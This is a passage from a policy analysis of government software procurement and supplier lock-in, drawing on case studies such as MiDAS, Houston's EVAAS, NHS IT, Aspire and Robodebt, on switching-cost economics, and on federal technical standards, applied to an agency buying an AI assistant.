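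A state review found that 93% of the fraud determinations made by the computer system were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, at a later stage, the agency reversed 47.5% of the cases from 2013 to 2015 that it had reviewed so far in 2017. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so neither is an error rate for all the system's determinations. According to Bridge Michigan, the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action and awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system. Years after the scandal, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported on an audit that found the agency had undercalculated fraud penalties about half the time. The auditors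 said the agency still had not programmed its fraud software correctly.

### Trade secrets in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district used EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS, to judge its teachers. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. Dividing the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, gives an index. A teacher whose index is below −2 receives the lowest of five ratings. If two teachers have scores of −4.02 and −3.98, each with a standard error of 2, their indices are −2.01 and −1.99, so only the first receives the lowest rating, although the difference between their scores is statistically meaningless.

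Teachers could lose their jobs over the rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive school years between 20% and 25% of them left. The teachers' union sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to do so. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but still could not reproduce the scores.

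The district could not easily correct a known mistake. Because EVAAS compares teachers with one another, changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have had to pay SAS again, and the new run might have changed every other teacher's score.

The court's reasoning separates verification from specification. The verification question was whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. The court sided with the teachers on this, since they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were right. The specification question was whether the score measured good teaching at all. Here the court sided with the district, because the constitution lets a government use "blunt tools" as long as they have some rational connection to its purpose. One of the union's own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with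 teachers' effect on test results. The ruling came before trial and let the teachers' claim about checking their scores go forward without finally deciding it.

The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It wrote that if an agency makes high-stakes decisions with an algorithm too secret for people to challenge, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The buyer therefore carries the legal risk of the seller's secrecy and should negotiate access before signing. Public records laws are a poor substitute, because an agency cannot release or inspect something its supplier never had to hand over. According to the Texas Attorney General, a promise of confidentiality is not enough to withhold information in Texas, and specific facts must show that the information is a trade secret. But the Houston district also refused requests by saying it did not have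 the material.

Despite the secrecy, the district could have asked for an independent laboratory to recalculate a sample of scores under a confidentiality agreement. The Texas court discusses a Tennessee case about a similar SAS product, in which neither side disputed that the algorithms had passed validation. Houston therefore failed to verify the scores both because the supplier refused to share its methods and because the district decided not to pay anyone to examine the results.

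### The price of changing or leaving

BT's contract for the NHS programme in London set a limit of 30 defects in testing, but in November 2009 its hospital system, Millennium, had 84. This counted against BT in the negotiations that followed, but the Department had no good alternative. The new contract cut the price by £73 million, or 7%. It also cut the number of hospital trusts due to receive the system from 31 to 15 and dropped the London ambulance service and more than 1,200 family doctors' practices. The National Audit Office pointed out that the average cost per hospital trust rose by at least 18%.

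The Department tried to leave its contract with Fujitsu in the South of England. Fujitsu had installed Millennium at eight hospital trusts there when the two sides disagreed over what Fujitsu called "new requirements". The Department said most of these were repairs needed to make the system fit for use, while Fujitsu regarded all of them as additions that deserved extra payment. A benefits agency and an AI supplier could have the same dispute about an assistant that mishandles an unusual household, with the agency seeing a fault and the supplier seeing a request for a new feature.

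After ten months of talks, the Department ended the contract in May 2008. It could not switch Millennium off without endangering patients, so Fujitsu kept the eight sites running. The old contract no longer bound Fujitsu, and it doubled its charges, which is hold-up much as Williamson described it. Fujitsu received £80 million for this work in the year before BT took over, more than the £71 million it had earned for the original delivery.

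The installed system also influenced which supplier replaced Fujitsu. Hospitals in the South most often told the Department that they wanted the system another supplier, CSC, was developing. The Department estimated that CSC would cost £119 million less than Fujitsu's last proposal, and BT £8 million more. It chose BT because only BT had experience of running Millennium. That may have been wise, since CSC's system was badly delayed and by March 2011 had not reached any of the 35 mental health trusts due to get it. The Department had no market price to compare with BT's offer of £278 million for the existing sites. It paid the research firm Gartner to examine the costs and then negotiated £40 million off, which supports the prediction that buyers with expertise get better terms.

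A buyer can also lose power to demand changes by breaking its own promises. The Department of Health had promised to make 160 trusts available to CSC but could not. The Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) concluded that this weakened the Department's position even though CSC had performed poorly. The likely bill for CSC's record system was £572 million for 22 trusts, or £26 million each. The committee had warned in its *IT in the NHS report* (2009) that taxpayers might have to pay suppliers even if trusts turned the systems down. The government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, whose forecast cost reached £9.8 billion, excluding several large items. The dispute with Fujitsu was still in arbitration in 2013, after £31.5 million in legal costs.

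The Aspire contract made HMRC dependent on its suppliers in a less dramatic way. From July 2004 HMRC bought its tax systems, computers, telephones and data centres through a single arrangement led by Capgemini. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) shows that the service improved. Staff lost an average of 387 working minutes each to IT failures in 2013–14, down from 2,736 six years earlier. HMRC paid £7.9 billion over almost ten years, and the suppliers kept £1.2 billion of that as profit.

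HMRC could see whether its computers worked, but for years it did not find out whether it was paying too much for them. Hodge (2014), in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*, said that HMRC spent £5 billion without first checking whether other providers could offer a better deal, although it had evidence that it was paying above market prices. She expected the total to reach £10.4 billion by 2017, more than double the first estimate. Aspire took 84% of HMRC's IT spending (Agbonlahor, 2014, *NAO*), so few HMRC staff had the chance to manage other suppliers. In the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*, the head of the office said that a client must keep enough independent expertise to challenge its supplier. HMRC recognised this only part way through the contract.

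To take the work back, HMRC had to rebuild that expertise while still collecting the country's taxes. It planned to replace Aspire with many separate contracts and employ more technical staff directly, in a programme called Columbus. Accountancy Age's *HMRC lacks 'the capability' to deal with Aspire switchover, NAO finds* (2016) gives the programme's budget as £700 million and the expected savings as about £200 million a year. On those figures, the move would pay for itself three and a half years after completion, if nothing went wrong. In *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published* (2015), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called HMRC overly complacent about the scale of the change.

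Other public bodies still struggle to replace an IT supplier, and a contract's end date is of little use to them if they have no replacement ready. NS&I, the British state savings bank, relies on the IT company Atos under a contract that ends in March 2028. The UK Parliament's *NS&I's transformation programme* reports that NS&I's consultants doubt it can finish replacing the arrangement by then, and that work on the core banking system is at an early stage.

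### Robodebt, a scheme the government ran itself

Robodebt is a reason not to expect too much from governments owning and running such systems themselves. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services developed the proposal itself and began the scheme in 2015. The department could learn how the calculation worked without a supplier's permission, and it could have stopped using the calculation at any time.

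The fault lay in the rule, known as income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$13,000 in the second half and received too much benefit. A computer that did this arithmetic correctly would still have produced a false debt. The Royal Commission found that the method, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

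In Robodebt the specification was precise but wrong. Verification by outsiders also worked to some extent. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the department carried on until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the commission that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The commission's preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality".

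The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Other counts of those affected are higher because they include people who had not repaid. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports more than 400,000 people with unlawful debts, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims.

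Ownership did not make the Australian government especially quick to correct its mistake, as a comparison with the bought systems suggests.

| Case | Main failure | Start | Turning point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS care records | Specification and change | Contracts from 2003 | Government announces dismantling, 2011 | 8 |
| Horizon | Verification | Introduced in 2000 | High Court ruling, 2019 | 19 |
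| MiDAS | Specification and verification | Disputed cases from 2013 | Agency promises staff checks, 2015 | 2 |
| Houston teacher scores | Verification | First used in 2011 | District ends contract, 2016 | 5 |
| Aspire | Change | Contract from 2004 | Contract due to end, 2017 | 13 |
| Robodebt | Specification, and unwillingness to act on checks | Begun in 2015 | Government stops averaging, 2019 | 4 |

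The turning points are different kinds of event, so the last column is only a rough guide. Robodebt's four years are close to Houston's five and longer than MiDAS's two. Robodebt ended without an expensive search for a new supplier, which is an advantage of ownership. But it ended after a court case, as did the Post Office's defence of Horizon. In both, officials had reasons to doubt the system for years and kept defending it. A contract clause giving a benefits agency full access to its assistant would not help if the agency's managers did not want to know what they would find.

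### How far the cases carry over

Auditors and judges investigate disasters much more often than successes, so the six cases cannot show how often government purchases fail. If a government signs 1,000 software contracts, 50 go badly wrong, and investigators write reports on 40 of the failures and 5 of the successes, then 89% of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Some reports do cover successes, such as the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Seventh Report* (2007), which drew on a study of successful IT programmes. But those programmes were chosen because they succeeded, so they do not give a rate either. Estimating how often buyers become locked in requires statistics on large numbers of contracts.

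Case reports are better at showing how a failure happened, though they seldom isolate one cause. The National Audit Office admitted that the causes of the benefit card's failure were hard to disentangle. Divided control between two purchasers might have made the project fail even with complete requirements. The records also reflect disputes in which each side had money at stake. Fujitsu and the Department of Health never agreed on who caused the delays in the South. Robodebt is a single case of a government running its own scheme, so it shows that ownership does not guarantee lawful behaviour but cannot show whether ownership usually helps.

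Horizon, MiDAS and Robodebt also differ technically from AI models because they followed explicit rules that people had written. An official could have found the error in income averaging by hand before the department sent any letters. Correcting a faulty line of code in such a system usually removes the fault. A language model has no line of code that defines a household. Its supplier can retrain it or add an instruction, but either remedy may change answers to other questions, somewhat as correcting one Houston teacher's data could change everyone else's score. Seeing the model's weights would not solve this problem, whereas seeing SAS's equations might have helped the teachers.

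A buyer of AI has one advantage over the sub-postmasters who used Horizon. A benefits agency can test its assistant on thousands of invented households overnight and compare the answers with its own rules, without needing to see the supplier's code. Sub-postmasters could not check Horizon's totals by running thousands of invented transactions through it.

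## Statistical studies of lock-in and buyer skill

Records of many purchases can show how often buyers stay with their current supplier. Economists have used such records to study purchases of mainframes, the large central computers on which US federal agencies stored files and processed cheques in the 1970s.

### Incumbents in the federal mainframe market

In the 1990 working paper *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, which preceded a 1993 journal article, Greenstein compared successive federal computer inventories to work out what each office bought between 1972 and 1983. The main sample covers 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers by offices that previously had mainframes from one supplier or none.

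Greenstein used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how likely a buyer is to pick each of several options. Each supplier gets a score, u, based on its history with the office and what the office needs. A supplier's chance of winning is eᵘ divided by the sum of eᵘ for all five suppliers.

A supplier that already had a mainframe in the office scored 1.73 points higher, with a standard error of 0.28. This multiplied its odds against each rival by e^1.73, or about 5.6. Among five otherwise equally attractive suppliers, a single incumbent would have a 5.6/(5.6 + 4), or about 58%, chance of winning, instead of 20%. Having sold the office any computer equipment added another 1.18 points. If none of the other four had sold it any, the incumbent's chance would rise to 82%.

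These figures show that offices tended to stay with the same company, but not whether they stayed because leaving was expensive or because they liked the machines. IBM's results help to separate the two explanations. In industry surveys, about 90% of IBM's private customers stayed with it, but at federal offices that had only IBM mainframes, IBM won about 56% of the next purchases. Many people in federal computing blamed the lower federal figure on Jack Brooks, a congressman who was said to watch IBM purchases especially closely.

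Greenstein found another cause. Many of these offices had IBM's old 1400 series, whose programs were hard to move even to IBM's newer machines, and IBM had no advantage as the incumbent in those offices. In offices with the newer 360 or 370 family, which offered compatible upgrades, IBM's advantage was nearly as large as other incumbents'. This suggests that the cost of converting programs kept many offices loyal, although Greenstein could not rule out that offices with the newer machines had needs that IBM met best.

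The amount an office had invested with its supplier mattered little once the analysis treated IBM separately. Greenstein suggests this is because most switching costs may be one-off, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. If AI is similar, a small agency with one AI assistant could be as reluctant to switch suppliers as a large department. Greenstein later used agencies' own studies of conversion costs in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (1995), and concluded that mainframes of the late 1970s had many of the typical features of lock-in.

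### What leaving would cost the benefits agency

Suppose that moving the benefits agency's assistant to another supplier would cost $180,000: $60,000 to reconnect it to the case records, $50,000 for security approval, $40,000 to rework the prompts and rerun the tests, and $30,000 to retrain caseworkers. These figures are invented to illustrate how a switching cost, S, protects a supplier.

If the two models are equally good, a rival wins only if

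rival's price + S < incumbent's price.

If the incumbent asks $400,000 for a three-year renewal, the rival must charge less than $220,000. A rival whose costs are $250,000 would lose money at that price, even though its costs are $150,000 below the incumbent's price. The incumbent could raise its price to almost $430,000 before this rival could profitably win the contract.

The same sum determines whether the agency will leave over bad behaviour. Suppose the assistant gives 100 wrong answers a year that the rival's model would get right, and each costs the agency $400 in caseworkers' time. Over three years these errors would cost $120,000, which is less than S, so leaving would cost the agency more than staying if the two prices are equal. A threat to leave would be believable only if the agency expected more than 150 such errors a year.

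But the agency's budget does not include what families lose. If each wrong answer also costs a family $1,500 in unclaimed benefits, the total over three years is $570,000, and the public would gain from the switch. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore tolerate more errors than it should.

Price and behaviour can also justify a move together when neither does alone. With expected harm H from staying, the agency should leave if

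rival's price + S < incumbent's price + H.

If the rival charges $250,000, the agency saves $150,000 on price and avoids $120,000 of harm. Neither amount exceeds S, but their sum of $270,000 does.

S should include only costs that the agency could avoid by staying with its supplier. If the supplier is about to retire the current version of its model, the agency may have to spend $70,000 adapting to the new version even if it stays, and S then falls to $110,000. The agency would be in much the same position as the offices with IBM's 1400 series, and should invite rival bids before it starts adapting.

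### When a buyer should ignore switching costs

In the 1970s, agencies complained that GSA, which supervised large computer purchases, had no systematic way to add switching costs to a rival's bid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied six purchases and concluded in 1980 that counting these costs would have changed the winner in two of them. GSA then began to estimate switching costs before each purchase.

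Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that counting switching costs when comparing bids can be a mistake, because suppliers who know the costs will be counted bid differently. Suppose ten agencies each need an assistant. Supplier A can provide one for $100,000 and supplier B for $120,000, and changing suppliers costs an agency $50,000. The winner in each case bids just low enough to beat the other supplier.

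| Current supplier | If the buyer counts switching costs | If the buyer ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| A | A wins at $170,000 | A wins at $120,000 |
| B | B wins at $150,000 | A wins at $120,000, and switching costs $50,000 |

If agencies count the switching cost, A can charge its existing customers B's cost plus $50,000. If they ignore it, A can charge no more than B's cost, but B's customers have to pay to switch. When three of the ten agencies are with B, ignoring the switching cost is cheaper overall, at $1.35 million against $1.64 million. When eight are with B, counting it is cheaper, at $1.54 million against $1.6 million. The two rules cost the same when five-sevenths of the agencies are with B, the less efficient supplier.

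Counting only part of the switching cost can be better still. In Cabral and Greenstein's example, half the offices use the less efficient supplier and switching costs vary from office to office. The best rule in that case counts 21.5% of the switching cost.

An agency buying alone would struggle to use this result because, once the bids are in, it saves money by staying with B, and B knows this. The rule works only if suppliers believe the buyer will switch even when switching costs more. GSA could make that believable because it chose the winners, while the agencies that had to move bore the cost and complained. The model also assumes identical products and known costs, and leaves out any harm to the public during a changeover. A joint buyer of AI assistants could leave the cost of rewriting prompts out of its bid comparison, but it should count the harm to claimants if they would get worse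 advice for a month.

### Cloud services today

The closest modern evidence concerns cloud services, the computing power and software tools that companies rent out over the internet. Many agencies reach AI models through the same companies. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, found that fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider in a year. That figure covers private as well as public customers.

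Such a low rate does not prove lock-in by itself, since customers also told the CMA that providers offered good quality and innovation. But the CMA found several obstacles to leaving. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, their services differ in features and interfaces, and staff who know one cloud often lack the skills for another. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest providers, had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which would be hard to sustain if customers could leave easily.

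The cloud figure is not comparable with the mainframe figures, which count purchases rather than years. When a mainframe wore out or became too small, the office had to compare suppliers. A cloud subscription can continue indefinitely, so it may never prompt a comparison. An AI model that the supplier updates in place is more like the cloud subscription.

The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% above the competitive level. It chose the 5% only as an illustration and did not measure what lock-in costs customers. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, reports an estimate of £60 million in annual public-sector costs from the Open Cloud Coalition, which supports action against Microsoft and so has an interest in the answer.

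In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft promised to lower egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds, and the CMA did not open a formal investigation into cloud services (Steptoe, *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, 2026). By October the CMA thought further action was possible (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

*Cloud Computing* (2024), by the US government auditor GAO, draws on interviews with officials at six randomly chosen federal agencies, too few to represent the whole government. Five agencies had encountered restrictive software licences. Three had to buy new licences to use software in the cloud that they already used on their own machines. Three dealt with suppliers that required or encouraged them to run the software on the supplier's own cloud. One had to pay to regain ownership of its data when a contract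 ended.

None of the agencies that reported higher costs could tell GAO how much extra they had paid or would pay. The problem may be small, since officials also said they had encountered few such restrictions and did not consider them a priority. But an agency that does not record these costs cannot confirm this or calculate S when the contract comes up for renewal.

Some officials had configured their software to suit one cloud provider and said that reconfiguring it for another would be prohibitively expensive. Because no contract term had created this lock-in, a ban on unfair licence terms would not help them. Negotiation can help when licence terms are the problem. One agency told GAO that other concessions in its contract had offset the price of buying its licences again.

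The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) warns against using several clouds at once as an easy remedy for lock-in. This adds technical complexity and cost, few people know more than one platform well, and the buyer may have to give up useful features that only one provider offers. For the benefits agency, running a second model constantly could cost more than the bargaining power is worth. Checking occasionally that a second model could take over would be cheaper.

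### Whether skilled buyers do better

An agency also needs people who can work out S, compare models and negotiate. The British government has few such people for its most important technology contracts. According to the National Audit Office, the public sector spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology, but the central team that manages relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers has 15 people. Departments manage their own contracts, but officials told the auditors that they put much more effort into signing a contract than managing it. The centre also had very little information on how well suppliers had performed, so a supplier's poor record on one contract might not count against it on the next.

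Several departmental technology chiefs told the National Audit Office that colleagues could exclude them from advising on purchases. Commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that specialists considered essential for maintaining a system, and recorded the removal as a saving. In the benefits agency, a commercial team might delete the requirement to export prompts and test results in a reusable form. The contract would look cheaper when signed, but S would rise for years.

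The effect of buyers' skill on results is harder to show. The auditors examined five large digital programmes whose costs rose by 26%, from £12.4 billion to £15.7 billion, and whose delays totalled 29 years. They named the government's handling of suppliers as one cause. But all five programmes had run into difficulties, and the auditors did not compare them with similar programmes that had better buyers. In 2022–23, officials gave the worst rating to 5 of 31 digital programmes (16%), compared with 10% of all major programmes. Five is only about two more than a 10% rate would give, and digital programmes may simply be harder to deliver.

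A simple comparison of skilled and unskilled teams could also mislead. If departments put their best negotiators on their hardest contracts, those contracts may still go worse than average, and skill will look useless. A better test would compare the same office's results before and after it lost experienced staff for reasons unrelated to its contracts.

Buyers also influence how much competition they get. Kang and Miller (2016) note that government contracts often attract few bidders, and that officials sometimes allow only one. Their statistical model separates the possible reasons, which include the cost of seeking and processing bids, concern for quality, and corruption. A single bid is weak evidence of lock-in because the official may have decided that looking for a second was not worth the effort. In *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, Greenstein (1995) found that whether federal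 agencies skipped competition for mainframes depended on the amount of rivalry between suppliers and the value of the purchase.

In Kang and Miller's model, a skilled buyer offers its existing bidders a choice of contracts, each with a base price and rules for changing it if the work costs more or takes longer than planned. Low-cost and high-cost sellers prefer different contracts, so their choices reveal information about their costs that they would not volunteer. The buyer can then pay low-cost sellers less without driving the others away. Designing these contracts takes time and experience, which a benefits agency with one purchasing officer may not have.

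### Replacing a language model

Switching language models should be easier than switching mainframes in one important respect. Every major language model accepts instructions in ordinary language, whereas a program written for one company's mainframe often would not run on another's. The agency could send its system prompt and eligibility rules to a rival's model today and get sensible answers. A platform such as GSA's USAi makes it even easier to compare models. AI models can also help rewrite the prompts and software for the models that replace them.

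Other parts of the work may be as hard as before. A new model may need its own security approval, particularly if it will handle people's incomes and addresses. Prompts tuned to one model may not suit another. For instance, a prompt that warns three times against guessing a household's size could make the new model ask for the size repeatedly. The agency would also have to rerun its tests, and might find that some of them reward the old model's phrasing as well as its accuracy.

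Integrations are likely to cost the most if the assistant becomes an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. An agent that opens case files, requests documents and schedules appointments needs many connections to other software, and two models may use them differently even when both understand the instructions. The National Audit Office found that moving cloud applications to another provider almost always takes significant work because of customisations and integrations like these. If the agency rents its model through the cloud company that also stores its case records, it may also face egress fees, which are charges for moving data out.

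These costs are inferred from cloud services and from how language models work, not measured. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude doesn't measure them, since a deadline can be longer or shorter than the work requires. But the agency could measure much of its own S before renewal. It could run its test cases on a rival's model with the existing prompt, then record how many staff days it takes to rework the prompt until the rival matches the current model's score. If that took ten days at $800 a day, the work would cost $8,000, and the agency would know that most of its switching cost lay in security approval and integrations. It could then write portability terms for those parts into the next contract.

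## Technical standards that governments set by buying

Portability terms protect one agency under one contract. A government can also choose a technical standard and tell all its agencies to buy only products that meet it. Contract theory suggests that such a large buyer should get more from suppliers than the benefits agency could alone. The US federal government has tried this with software since the 1980s. Most of its standards came with a conformance test, a fixed test that a product must pass to count as meeting the standard. Independent laboratories often ran these tests.

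### Security classes for operating systems

In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for judging the security of commercial computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, evaluated products and placed them in classes from D, the lowest, to A1. In class C2, users could decide who could read their files, and the system kept a log for auditors. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce labels such as "secret", so that no program could copy a secret file to where someone without clearance could read it.

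Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication, describes the results in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The centre expected suppliers to reach C2 quickly and then climb to the higher classes because customers would want the labels, but few did. IBM built a B2 version of one operating system and then gave it to a security consultancy. Of the 76 evaluations that the centre completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above. Strict labels made an experimental naval message system almost unusable, which showed why even the armed forces hesitated.

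The government then settled for a lower standard. Under a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", it told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre completed an average of three evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991 and a total of 39 in the next four years, although some of the 39 were for new versions of the same product. Most large suppliers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so an agency that bought an ordinary product usually got a compliant one. But Lipner leaves open whether suppliers would have added the same features without the Orange Book.

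The wording of the criteria also caused trouble. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the published version left them out, and evaluators had to interpret its general phrases themselves. IBM's security product RACF, which the draft had named as a candidate for C2, received only C1. Suppliers and evaluators argued over how to interpret the criteria in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. According to one entry, "security relevant" meant anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A benefits agency that requires "accurate and appropriate" answers from an AI model can expect similar arguments unless it attaches examples.

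The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999 but at first kept its broad examinations and heavy documentation. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. The participating countries eventually settled for narrow lists of security features and tests of whether those features worked. In 2014 the US scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems gave too little benefit to justify their cost. After three decades, evaluators had largely replaced judgments about whether a system was secure with tests of whether particular functions worked as described.

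### Testing encryption

FIPS 140 is a federal standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified data must choose modules that have passed testing against the standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, runs the testing scheme with its Canadian counterpart. An accredited laboratory gives the module known keys and messages and compares the results with the correct ones. The laboratory also checks other properties, such as how the module stores keys and whether it detects its own failures.

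Encryption suits this kind of test because every input has one undisputed correct output, or a small set of them. A 2002 law removed agencies' power to waive the standard, and suppliers that want federal customers accept the expense. The main drawback is that a certificate covers only a particular version of a module, so a supplier that repairs a fault may need a new validation. Agencies therefore sometimes have to choose between a certified version and a repaired one.

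A correct test can also enforce a bad specification. For several years, NIST's approved methods included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening. A module that implemented it correctly could still pass the test. NIST withdrew its approval after press reports in 2013 strengthened the suspicion.

### Mandates for a programming language and a network

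Two other federal standards required products that most of the market did not want, and they failed despite testing. In the 1970s the Defense Department's programmers used an estimated 450 programming languages and dialects, which made software expensive to maintain. The department therefore designed a new language, Ada, and from 1987 required it for new software. Compilers, the programs that turn Ada code into something a computer can run, had to pass a set of official test programs. These tests showed that a compiler handled the language correctly, but not that software written in Ada, such as a missile's, worked.

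The department hoped private firms would adopt Ada as well. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review by independent experts, reports an estimate that only 2% of computer applications in the United States used Ada. Fewer than 5% of American professional programmers worked in it. Early Ada compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, while compilers for the rival language C were easier to build and were usually available first on new computers. The commercial software market had also grown so much that the department's share of it shrank, although the department needed no less software than before.

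Programmes that wanted to use a language other than Ada were supposed to apply for a waiver, but many ignored the process, according to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* of the same review. The reviewers found that Ada gave better software at lower lifetime cost in weapons and battle management, though they admitted that the data were patchy and that they had relied partly on expert judgement. They advised the department to keep the mandate for those uses and drop it for the rest, but the department dropped it altogether. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, explained to the department's staff that programmes could now choose a language on engineering grounds, without a waiver. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the office that had promoted Ada since 1980 was due to close in 1998.

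GOSIP, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, did worse. It required federal networks to use OSI, a family of data-exchange rules developed by international standards bodies. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted the standard in February 1989 and began to enforce it in August 1990 for all new network purchases and major upgrades. NIST pointed buyers to public registers that listed suppliers' verified claims of conformance and the products that worked together.

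But a rival family of rules, the one behind today's internet, already had more commercial products, as NIST acknowledged when a federal panel reviewed the policy. Agencies could meet the mandate by buying OSI products and still run something else to satisfy their users. Observers told Tech Monitor that agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under the rules. Purchase records alone would therefore have made GOSIP look much more successful than it was. In 1995 the government approved a revised standard and stopped requiring any particular set of network rules (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146–2*, 1995).

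### The default settings of Windows

The closest precedent for specifying an AI model's behaviour is a federal attempt to control how Microsoft Windows behaved on government computers. Windows was a mass-market product that the government could not rewrite, but it had hundreds of settings, including the minimum password length and whether ordinary users could install software.

The Air Force began this work around 2004, when its chief information officer, John Gilligan, was preparing to renegotiate its contract with Microsoft and asked for Windows XP with secure settings already in place. According to Nextgov's *Security First* (2009), Gilligan knew that experts disagreed about what "secure" meant, so he asked the NSA which settings would stop the most attacks. Computer makers then installed the agreed settings before delivery.

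The Air Force's Windows differed less from the standard product than some reports suggested. In *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*, Schneier first took the story as proof that governments can use their purchasing power to make software safer. Roger Grimes, a Microsoft engineer, replied that there was no special version and that the Air Force ran the same Windows as everyone else, with settings that any customer could change. The equivalent for an AI model would be controlling its configuration without changing its weights.

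The Air Force needed about two years to test its applications against the new settings. More than three-quarters of the conflicts came from programs that required ordinary users to have administrator rights or that wrote to protected parts of Windows. By April 2007, over 425,000 of the Air Force's 510,198 computers used the standard configuration (Heitkamp, 2007, *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations*). Units had requested 197 exceptions. The Air Force approved only a small number, but these affected more than 50,000 computers, so a count of exceptions would have understated their reach. The network reapplied the settings at every logon and every 90 minutes after that, which quickly undid any unauthorised change.

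In March 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, extended the idea to the whole government as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC). The first full version contained 674 settings for Windows XP and Vista, each specific enough for a computer to check. For example, a scanning program could read a machine's minimum password length, compare it with the required number and record a pass or a failure. NIST created a common format for writing down the settings and how to check them, so that agencies could choose among rival scanners. The scanners had to pass a test at one of ten independent laboratories, and a pass was valid for a year.

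OMB also wrote a contract clause, which Evans and Denett (2007) recommended to agencies in *Ensuring New Acquisitions Include Common Security Configurations*. Under the clause, suppliers had to certify that their products worked fully on computers with the standard settings, and installing, updating or patching a product "shall not alter the configuration settings". This gave the buyer a limited form of change control, because suppliers could change their own products freely but not the government's settings. In February 2008 the government added a requirement for common security configurations to its main purchasing regulation (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-004, Common Security Configurations*, 2008).

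Agencies were much less consistent than the Air Force. GAO's *Information Security* (2010) examined the 24 largest and found that none had applied every setting to every relevant computer by September 2009, nineteen months after the deadline. Eleven had each finished applying a reduced set of their own choosing. All 23 agencies that supplied lists of deviations had relaxed some settings, and three had each relaxed between 76 and 130, up to a fifth of the total. The most common deviation, at 21 agencies, was from the setting that made computers use encryption methods that met federal standards.

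Many deviations had practical reasons. Some settings stopped network printing, broke older programs or blocked legitimate government websites. OMB had also set an unrealistic timetable. Agencies had to submit their plans about three months before they learned what the settings were, and only one scanner had passed its laboratory test in time for the first compliance reports. OMB later removed 40 settings, partly because agencies had found them hard to apply.

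The contract clause spread slowly. Eight of the 24 agencies had put it in their contracts, three had done so in part and thirteen had not. Allen (2007), in *Ensuring New Acquisitions Include Common Security Configurations*, told purchasing chiefs at the Justice Department to include the certification in all appropriate solicitations "immediately", but GAO still listed the department among the thirteen more than two years later.

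Independent checks found that agencies had both under-reported and over-reported their compliance. GSA scanned samples of computers at three agencies and found that each had implemented more of the policy than it had reported. The Interior Department's inspector general found average compliance of 68% and 323 deviations that nobody had approved under the department's rules. The scanners also made errors. If the standard required twelve characters in a password and an agency required fourteen, some tools could record a failure because the values differed. Other settings needed a person to check them.

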